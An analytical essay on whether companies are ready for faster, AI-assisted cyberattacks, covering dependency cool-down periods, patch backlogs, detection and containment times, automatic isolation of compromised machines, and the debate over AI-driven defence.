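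All these collections contain only attacks that somebody discovered, so they probably make detection look faster than it is. Popular packages also have more people watching them. In October 2026, *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) described eight malicious npm packages that attackers had published since August 2023. A seven-day wait is useless against a package that stays online for years. Santos-Grueiro also left out attacks like ChainDrop, in which the intruder controls the project's own release process. A wait should still help there if the registry removes the release quickly, because the rule depends only on a release's age, not on its proof of origin.

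Few projects used a waiting period when Martin recommended one. Tanaka and colleagues studied 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot and found that only 135 had adopted its optional cool-down period in the ten months to April 2026, most of them choosing seven days. According to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026), a three-day wait became the default on 14 July, about six weeks after Martin's article. A company that uses Dependabot now gets this protection without doing anything.

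The default applies only to updates that Dependabot proposes. A developer who installs a package by hand can still get a version that is ten minutes old, unless the installer has its own waiting rule. pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, now waits one day by default, but Santos-Grueiro found that it accepts a newer release if no suitable version is old enough. Recent versions enforce the wait strictly only if the user sets it explicitly.

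### Who finds the bad release if everyone waits

A blog post titled *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that the waiting period depends on other people getting hacked first. Those who don't wait act as unpaid testers for those who do. If all users waited a week, there would be no early victims to raise the alarm, and the malicious release might spread a week later.

This problem is less serious because victims aren't the only people who find malicious releases. Security companies and researchers also scan new packages automatically, and a waiting period gives them time to do so. A participant in the Lobsters forum discussion *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* points out that scanners regularly find and report malware on PyPI. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) describes an automated detector that found 219 malicious packages there. PyPI's staff confirmed and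 removed all of them.

However, people had downloaded those 219 packages 39,420 times in three months, so the scanning did not catch them before anyone was exposed. Most of the packages imitated the names of real ones, which may make them easier to recognise than a malicious update to a genuine library. The result shows that scanners can find malware without a victim reporting it, but it does not show that they would catch an attack like the one on axios within three days.

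Attackers can also change their methods to avoid the scanners. In the PyPI study, 94.4% of the malicious packages acted during installation, so installation is an obvious place to look. But the worm that Antipov describes ran only when somebody used the infected code normally. Datadog expects patient attackers to delay the harmful code until the waiting period is over. A scanner could still find that code by reading it, but one that only watches what a package does in its first few days would miss it.

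If everyone waited, good scanning would therefore be more important. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues that waiting does not create trust and recommends software that quarantines suspicious releases. Sonatype sells such software, but its point is fair, because a release that nobody examines for seven days is no safer than it was on the first day.

### Security fixes that should not wait

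A cool-down period that applied to every release would also delay fixes for known flaws. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Rapid7's figures for the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, if a company held back every fix for seven days, most of the flaws that attackers went on to use would already be under attack when the wait ended. According to Townsend, high-severity flaws were exploited within three days on average.

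The usual solution is to exempt security fixes from the wait. When maintainers repair a known flaw, a public database normally publishes an *advisory*, a notice that lists the affected versions and the version that fixes the flaw. Dependabot compares advisories with the versions a project uses and, if it finds a match, proposes the fix immediately, however new the release is. Other new versions still wait three days. An attacker can't get around the rule just by calling a malicious release an urgent security fix, because the exemption depends on the advisory.

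The exemption doesn't cover fixes that have no advisory yet. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found that npm maintainers often fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, and release the fix without saying that it concerns security. Dependabot treats such a release as an ordinary update. Users who follow the rule therefore remain exposed until their wait ends or the advisory appears, while attackers can already study the fix. A shorter wait reduces this risk, which is a good reason to prefer three days to seven if both stop nearly the same attacks.

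Exempting a release from the waiting period also removes that protection, and a program can't easily distinguish a genuine fix from a fake one. In July 2023, a maintainer of semver, a package with about a billion downloads a week, manually published a security fix for an older version. pnpm has an optional rule, separate from its waiting period, that rejects releases with weaker proof of origin than earlier ones. That rule blocked the fix as a "possible package takeover". Santos-Grueiro found 994 projects that had made an exception for that version.

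Exempting an exact version is much safer than exempting the whole package. The same rule also blocked a genuine axios release, 0.30.3. A user who responded by exempting all of axios would also have let in the attacker's version, 0.30.4. At least 290 projects have exempted whole packages.

For many teams, a few days' wait is small compared with the delays they already have. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) examined projects that use Maven, a package system for the Java language. In 445 cases where a flaw became public before the project began to respond, the median time until somebody proposed an update was 105 days. A seven-day wait would lengthen that delay by about 7%. Automatic proposals help, but many projects that used Dependabot, a tool that makes them, still installed the fixes very late because a developer had to accept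 each change.

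## Whether companies are prepared for faster attacks

Companies are slow to install fixes for all kinds of software, not just programming libraries. That could be part of what "not ready" means in the headline above Philip Martin's article. But Martin gives no data on any company except his own and does not say what would count as ready.

Readiness is only worth arguing about if an outsider could check it. Two conditions cover most of what Martin fears. A ready company fixes known flaws before attackers use them against it. If an intruder gets in anyway, it stops him before he reaches a second machine or higher privileges:

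**time to first alert + containment time < breakout time**

Detection time matters because containment time starts only when an alert goes off. A company that notices an intruder after two weeks and blocks him a minute later has an excellent containment time, but it may already have lost its data.

Neither condition is enough alone. Fixing flaws promptly does nothing against a zero-day or a stolen password, and a company that leaves hundreds of known flaws open will repeatedly have to act faster than intruders.

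### How long known flaws stay open

For the 2026 edition of its yearly study of data breaches, the American telecoms company Verizon looked at how more than 13,000 organisations had dealt with flaws that CISA lists as already used by attackers. They had fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The median time to fix a flaw completely rose from 32 days to 43. That is slow compared with the attackers, since Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 started within a week of a flaw's disclosure.

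The data cover November 2024 to October 2025, before models like Mythos began finding flaws in bulk, so AI did not cause this decline. Verizon attributes it to the number of flaws, and Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that the number on CISA's list rose by nearly 50%. According to CyberScoop, Verizon's study calls patching "sisyphean" because companies often don't have time to install every fix.

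The security company Qualys supplied part of the data, and *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports a median of 9 days, compared with Verizon's 43. The figures probably differ because Qualys counts each affected machine separately, while Verizon measures the time until an organisation has fixed the flaw everywhere. If a flaw affects 100 machines, and a company fixes 60 within 9 days and the last on day 43, most of its repairs are quick, but an attacker could still get in through the last machine on day 42.

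Qualys's totals also show when companies began to fall behind. Some of the figures below follow from the others by simple arithmetic.

| Year | Cases of flaws on CISA's list | Still open 28 days after listing | Closed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 68.7 million | 31 million (45%) | About 38 million |
| 2024 | 295.8 million | About 80 million (27%) | About 216 million |
| 2025 | 527.3 million | 184 million (35%) | About 343 million |

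Verizon suggests that these data may show a "speed of light" for repairs, a limit on how fast any process that depends on human approval can go. Abbasi concludes that extra staff or tools can't close the gap and recommends automatic repair, which Qualys sells. But companies closed about nine times as many cases in 2025 as in 2022, and 59% more than in 2024, which doesn't look like a fixed limit. They fell behind in 2025 because the number of cases rose by 78%. Some of the growth may come from changes in which companies Qualys covers.

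The best available measure of the first condition is the share of cases that companies closed before CISA listed the flaw. CISA lists a flaw only after attackers have used it somewhere, so a company that waits for the listing may already have been attacked. In 2025, companies closed 12.1% of cases before the listing, down from 16.6% the year before. The number they closed early rose to a record 63.7 million, but the total number of cases grew faster.

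### The patch wave

On 1 May 2026, four weeks before Martin's article, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. He expected AI to quickly uncover flaws that would once have taken years to find. Software makers would release a rush of updates, and their customers would have to install them all. Computer Weekly quotes him predicting a "forced correction" of the insecure and outdated code that developers had left in all types of products.

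The wave arrived. By November, the largest software makers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, as Alexander Martin reported.

A small imbalance can quickly produce a long backlog. Suppose a company can install 100 fixes a week and used to receive 90. If it now receives 150, the backlog grows by 50 a week. After ten weeks, 500 fixes are waiting, and a new one will wait five weeks.

The company can still protect its most exposed systems by changing the order in which it installs fixes. If 20 of the 150 weekly fixes are for systems that anyone on the internet can reach, and it installs those first, none of the 20 needs to wait more than a week, though the other 130 will wait longer. The NCSC recommends this order, along with automatic updates wherever possible, and warns that companies may have to give up some old systems they cannot secure.

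Whitehouse later argued that patching faster would help organisations only up to a point, according to the show notes for the Risky Business podcast episode *NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse on surviving the "bugpocalypse"*. He also wants them to put fewer systems on the internet and design their networks better. Taking a server off the internet keeps outsiders from exploiting flaws that nobody has found yet, which updates cannot fix.

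### Why companies underinvest

The NCSC thinks underspending is much of the problem. In *Cyber chief* (2026), it blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and calls for urgent investment. When its head, Richard Horne, presented the annual review in November, he gave the examples of organisations running systems that the maker no longer supports and delaying upgrades to save money.

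For many of them, past experience made this a reasonable choice. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the median cost businesses reported for their most disruptive breach or attack of the year was £0. The 95th percentile was only £4,000, or £10,000 among medium and large businesses. An owner who compares those sums with the price of replacing an old system may well keep it. Horne warns that past costs are a poor guide because AI can now find weaknesses that attackers used to overlook.

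The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) follows the same medium and large organisations over several years. Those that had suffered an incident with real consequences were more likely to improve their basic protections afterwards, while those that had suffered no incident showed no significant trend in either direction. If companies learn mainly from their own breaches, a sudden rise in attacks will reach many of them before they have prepared.

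The government also plans to consult on whether technology companies should be liable for breaches caused by their insecure products. Liability could reduce the number of flaws in the long run, but companies would still need to install fixes on the old systems they already have.

### Detection and containment

The evidence for the second condition is thinner. In Mandiant's investigations, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days in 2025, far longer than the average breakout time of 29 minutes. Kutscher adds that companies found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024. In the other 48%, someone outside the company noticed first. Those companies could not have stopped the intruders in time, however fast they could react, because they did not know about the intrusion.

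IBM's yearly study gives much longer times. Organisations took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. A few very long cases can raise these averages well above the median. Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog, notes that all 602 organisations IBM surveyed had had a security incident. A company that stopped an intruder in ten minutes may never have counted the event as a breach, so the sample probably contains too few intrusions that were stopped quickly. The 64 days may also include much of the cleanup.

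Both studies describe companies that intruders had already breached, so neither shows what share of all companies could contain an intrusion within half an hour. To measure that, researchers would have to stage the same harmless intrusion at a random sample of companies and time the response.

Some companies could not tell how intruders had got in because the records were gone by the time they looked. Mandiant found spies who had hidden on network equipment for nearly 400 days, and companies commonly delete activity logs after 90 days.

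### Precautions by size of company

Official surveys can at least show how many companies have taken basic precautions. The British breaches survey, which Ipsos carried out for the government between August and December 2025, covers businesses of every size.

| Share of British businesses | Micro (under 10 staff) | Medium (50–249) | Large (250 or more) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have a formal incident response plan | 21% | 57% | 76% | 25% |
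| Review the risks from their direct suppliers | 12% | 30% | 48% | 15% |
| Noticed a breach or attack in the past year | 42% | 65% | 69% | 43% |

Three quarters of businesses had no formal plan for responding to an attack, so "most companies aren't ready" is true by this measure if every company counts equally. Most large companies did have a plan, but tiny businesses vastly outnumber all the others. A written plan is also weak evidence that a company can respond quickly, because it might require three signatures before anyone may disconnect a computer.

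Use of other precautions was also uneven. The UK government found that 81% of businesses kept their malware protection up to date, but only 47% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity in addition to a password. Only 30% monitored what users did on their systems. Small businesses, those with 10 to 49 staff, had become less prepared after improving the year before. For example, the share with a continuity plan that covered cyberattacks fell from 53% to 44%.

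Security companies publish readiness surveys of their own, which are weaker evidence. In Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), 46% of security leaders said they felt inadequately prepared for AI-driven attacks. Even if that figure is accurate, it is less than "most". It also measures confidence, which depends on more than the quality of a company's defences. Better defences probably don't explain why only 21% felt unprepared in Brazil, compared with 77% in Japan.

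Darktrace also has an interest in the answer, because it sells AI-driven countermeasures and respondents ranked "insufficient knowledge or use of AI-driven countermeasures" among the main obstacles. The results also depend on who was surveyed. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* contrasts its own survey, which selects businesses at random and includes the smallest, with surveys that leave out small organisations, question people only online or use partly representative samples.

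The wording of a question can change the result just as much. Only 5% of the medium and large businesses in the longitudinal survey said that their security budget was too small and might leave them exposed. Either they were better prepared than Darktrace's respondents, or managers are less willing to tell the government that they have underspent than to tell a security vendor that they feel unprepared.

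### Half an hour to respond

Martin's most important advice is to rebuild incident response for an attacker who works at machine speed, but he does not explain how to do it. Hutchins explains how in his essay on MalwareTech, although he disputes that AI is what makes attackers fast.

In many companies, an alert goes to a security operations centre, the team that monitors the network. An analyst checks whether it is real and, if so, declares an incident. People from other departments then discuss what to do, because the security team often has no authority to disconnect a machine. Hutchins says the process can take days.

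If a company takes an hour to respond to an alert, an intruder who breaks into an employee's laptop and needs the average 29 minutes to reach a second machine would get there before the company had responded. This would be true even if the company's software raised the alert the moment the intruder broke in.

| Minutes after the break-in | With human approval | With automatic isolation |
|---|---|---|
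| 0 | Alert fires | Alert fires |
| 1 | Alert waits in a queue | Software disconnects the laptop and locks the user's account |
| 15 | An analyst opens the alert | An analyst checks whether the alarm was real |
| 29 | **The intruder reaches a second machine** | The intruder is still cut off |
| 30 | The analyst declares an incident | |
| 45 | A manager agrees to disconnect the laptop | |
| 60 | The IT department disconnects it | |

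A response that depends on a chain of people comes 31 minutes too late, and by then they have disconnected either the wrong machine or only one of the machines that needed disconnecting. Automatic isolation succeeds with 28 minutes to spare.

Speeding up only one part of the response may not be enough. If an AI model does the analyst's work in one minute instead of 30, the two later steps still take 30 minutes, so the company acts two minutes too late. If the company instead lets the analyst disconnect the laptop without asking anyone, the response takes 30 minutes, which is one minute too late. Making both changes would cut the response to about a minute.

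Beating the average breakout time is also a low standard. If five intruders needed 5, 10, 15, 20 and 95 minutes to break out, the average would be 29 minutes, but a company that responded in 25 would stop only the slowest. The fastest breakout CrowdStrike recorded took 27 seconds. Even isolation within a minute would have been too late, so stopping that intruder would have required defences already in place.

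### What software should do without asking

Automatic isolation works best for alerts that employees rarely set off by accident. Hutchins's main example is *credential dumping*, in which an intruder copies the login secrets that a computer keeps in memory. He says *endpoint detection and response* (EDR) software, which companies run on their computers to detect intruders, recognises the common ways of doing this and raises few false alarms. Almost every EDR product can also disconnect a machine automatically, but companies don't turn this on, or they send the alert to an analyst like any other.

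The software should cut the machine off from the company network and the internet, and at the same time lock every account whose credentials the intruder may have copied. If the company isolates only the machine, the intruder can still use a stolen password from another one. The company then has to replace the stolen credentials, which it may hesitate to do if an important service depends on them.

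An ordinary malware alert is less clear, but Mandiant now recommends treating it as urgent. Kutscher explains that the first, apparently minor infection often prepares the way for a ransomware gang. A company could let the analyst on duty disconnect any employee's computer after a brief check, without a manager's approval.

Bigger steps, such as disconnecting a payment system or cutting off a whole office, can do serious damage and need a person with more authority to order them. The company should decide in advance who that is, name a deputy, and make sure one of them answers the phone at night. Dave Chismon's tests for automated defence, especially reach and reversibility, can help a company decide which steps to automate. Software can safely isolate one laptop by itself because the action affects one person and anyone can undo it in minutes.

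### The cost of false alarms

Hutchins argues that a company can always reconnect a computer but "can't un-ransom a network". The numbers support him for ordinary laptops. If a company's rule wrongly disconnects ten laptops a month, and each mistake loses an hour of work worth $60, the false alarms cost $7,200 a year. IBM puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, so the rule pays for itself if it prevents one such breach every 690 years or so.

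The rule is harder to justify for an important server. If an hour without the payment system costs $50,000 and the rule wrongly disconnects it for an hour ten times a year, the mistakes cost $500,000 a year. To cover that, the rule would have to prevent one average breach every ten years. A company might instead automatically lock the suspicious account or block a single connection, and let a person decide whether to shut down the server.

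IBM's average also comes from organisations that had an incident, and many small businesses would lose far less. But a small business has fewer laptops, so it would have fewer false alarms too.

Bad rules would make automatic isolation much more disruptive. Hutchins describes companies that turn on every possible alert and overwhelm their analysts with useless ones. If such a company automatically isolated a machine for every alert, its employees would hardly be able to work. Attackers who knew which alerts disconnect a machine could also trigger them on purpose. A sensible first step is to run a new rule for a few weeks without letting it isolate machines, count its mistakes, and then decide whether to turn it on.

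### Rehearsing from an assumed compromise

Martin and Hutchins both tell companies to assume that an attacker will get in. An exercise based on this assumption starts as if the break-in has already happened. The company gives authorised testers what a real intruder might obtain, such as an employee's laptop, a password or an internet-facing server. The defenders then try to stop the testers from reaching something criminals commonly want, such as customer data or control of the whole network.

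Hutchins wants the testers to behave like real attackers. Some try to win by any means, he says, which prepares the company for attacks that nobody will carry out. He also thinks automatic rules and protections inside the network should stop the testers without the security team's help. A defense that works only because a talented analyst happened to be watching may fail when that analyst is off shift.

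To check the second condition, the company has to record when the testers started, when the first alert fired, and when the testers could go no further. It can then compare the total time from start to finish with 29 minutes. Martin points out that the attacker "may not pause to sleep", so a test on a Sunday night is more informative than one on a Tuesday morning.

The exercise should also include restoring a system from backups, because a company can't otherwise know whether they work. Kutscher reports that ransomware gangs now try to destroy backups and the systems that manage a company's virtual machines, so that victims must either pay or rebuild. Mandiant recommends keeping backups separate from the company's main login system, in a form that nobody can change.

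### AI or ordinary automation

Martin writes that companies should start "by using AI aggressively on the defensive side". He tells them to experiment rather than wait for vendors, and to demand that their staff experiment too. Hutchins calls the idea of fighting AI with AI "entirely unproven".

Martin and Hutchins are partly arguing about different things. Martin's examples from Coinbase are all work done before a break-in: checking the company's own code, simulating attacks and strengthening infrastructure. Hutchins is mainly criticising products that replace the analysts in a security operations centre with AI agents. He complains that AI developers neglect defence, except for finding and managing vulnerabilities. A company could follow both men's advice by using a model to search its systems for weaknesses and a simple rule to isolate its laptops.

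Their real disagreement is about monitoring and response. Hutchins objects to letting AI run them for three reasons. The first is that models sacrifice accuracy for speed. The second is that a defender's model has a harder task than an attacker's, because it must sort through far more information and avoid disrupting the business. The third is that faster analysis doesn't help if the company then takes half an hour to act.

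Hutchins adds that models are slow, but judging by his own figures, this rarely seems to matter. He calculates that a leading model would need between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes to assess attack data as long as his article. Only the fastest models in that range would beat the 27-second breakout, but even the slowest would finish well before the average one. He also accepts that checking alerts faster would make attackers less successful if accuracy did not suffer. Models are therefore probably best used on ambiguous alerts, which fixed rules can't judge and a human analyst may not open for 15 minutes.

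Security vendors are also trying to shorten the delay after an alert. In November 2026, Microsoft released Perception, a system that uses separate AI agents to simulate attacks, investigate alerts and make repairs. Darktrace, a Microsoft partner, says security staff set the limits and approve high-impact actions. Ordinary automation needs the same division of authority, but here a model decides the less obvious cases.

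There is still little evidence that this works better. IBM (2026) reports that companies using "AI and automation" in security had lower breach costs, but companies that can afford such tools may also have better staff and newer systems, which could explain the difference. IBM also groups AI with automation, so its result supports Hutchins's view as much as Martin's.

Hutchins also argued in September that nobody could test AI defenders against AI attackers while there were so few AI attackers. The rise in attacks that autumn weakened this objection. Darktrace has since described activity linked to ARTEX on several customers' networks. In one case, five devices were in contact with the attackers' suspected servers between 23 October and 2 November. Darktrace's software detected signs of the intrusion, but the contact lasted ten days, so the case does not prove that the software can contain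 attacks at machine speed.

Hutchins would rather companies use defenses that work however fast an attack is. Credential Guard, the Windows feature that AISI turned off for Zero Energy, keeps intruders from reaching login secrets. Another Windows feature, LAPS, gives the local administrator account on each machine its own password. Without it, many companies use the same password on every machine, so an intruder who steals it can log in to all of them. Dividing the network also helps, since most employees' computers never need to connect directly to each other. Administrators should also never use their most powerful accounts to log in to an ordinary laptop.

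These protections need no AI, but they don't cover everything. Hutchins deliberately focuses on attacks that begin on an employee's computer. Kutscher describes spies who target routers and other network equipment that can't run EDR software, and criminals who steal the digital keys to cloud services. In one of Darktrace's cases, an intruder used a stolen identity to collect keys in a customer's cloud account, with no sign of the usual contact with an attacker's server. There was no laptop to isolate, and locking the account quickly would have helped only if a system had detected that it was being used strangely, which is harder to define in a simple rule.

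### What small firms can afford

Most businesses can't run a security operations centre. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or four to five full-time employees before holidays and illness. A company with nine employees can't do that. It has the most to gain from automatic isolation, because an attack at three in the morning would otherwise usually get no response.

A small firm can afford to follow most of the basic advice. The NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* lists five steps: put fewer systems online, install updates quickly, replace or carefully manage old technology, control who can log in, and prepare a tested response plan. A small firm can set its software to update automatically and turn on two-factor authentication for email and banking. The share of micro businesses that require two-factor authentication rose from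 35% to 43% in a year, according to the UK government. Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme covers five areas of basic protection, but only 24% of businesses had the controls for all five.

Backups may be the best investment after that. Cyber Readiness Institute's *2026 Verizon Cyber Report* says that small organisations made up 96% of the ransomware victims in Verizon's study, and that 69% refused to pay because they had reliable backups. Help Net Security gives the 69% for all ransomware victims and does not mention a reason, so backups may explain only some of the refusals. Still, a business that can restore its files has an alternative to paying the ransom.

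Among micro businesses, 44% already pay an outside company for cybersecurity. For them, the cheapest improvement may be a contract clause that lets the provider disconnect a computer or lock an account without first reaching the owner. Waiting for the owner to wake up and answer the phone would use up the 29 minutes.
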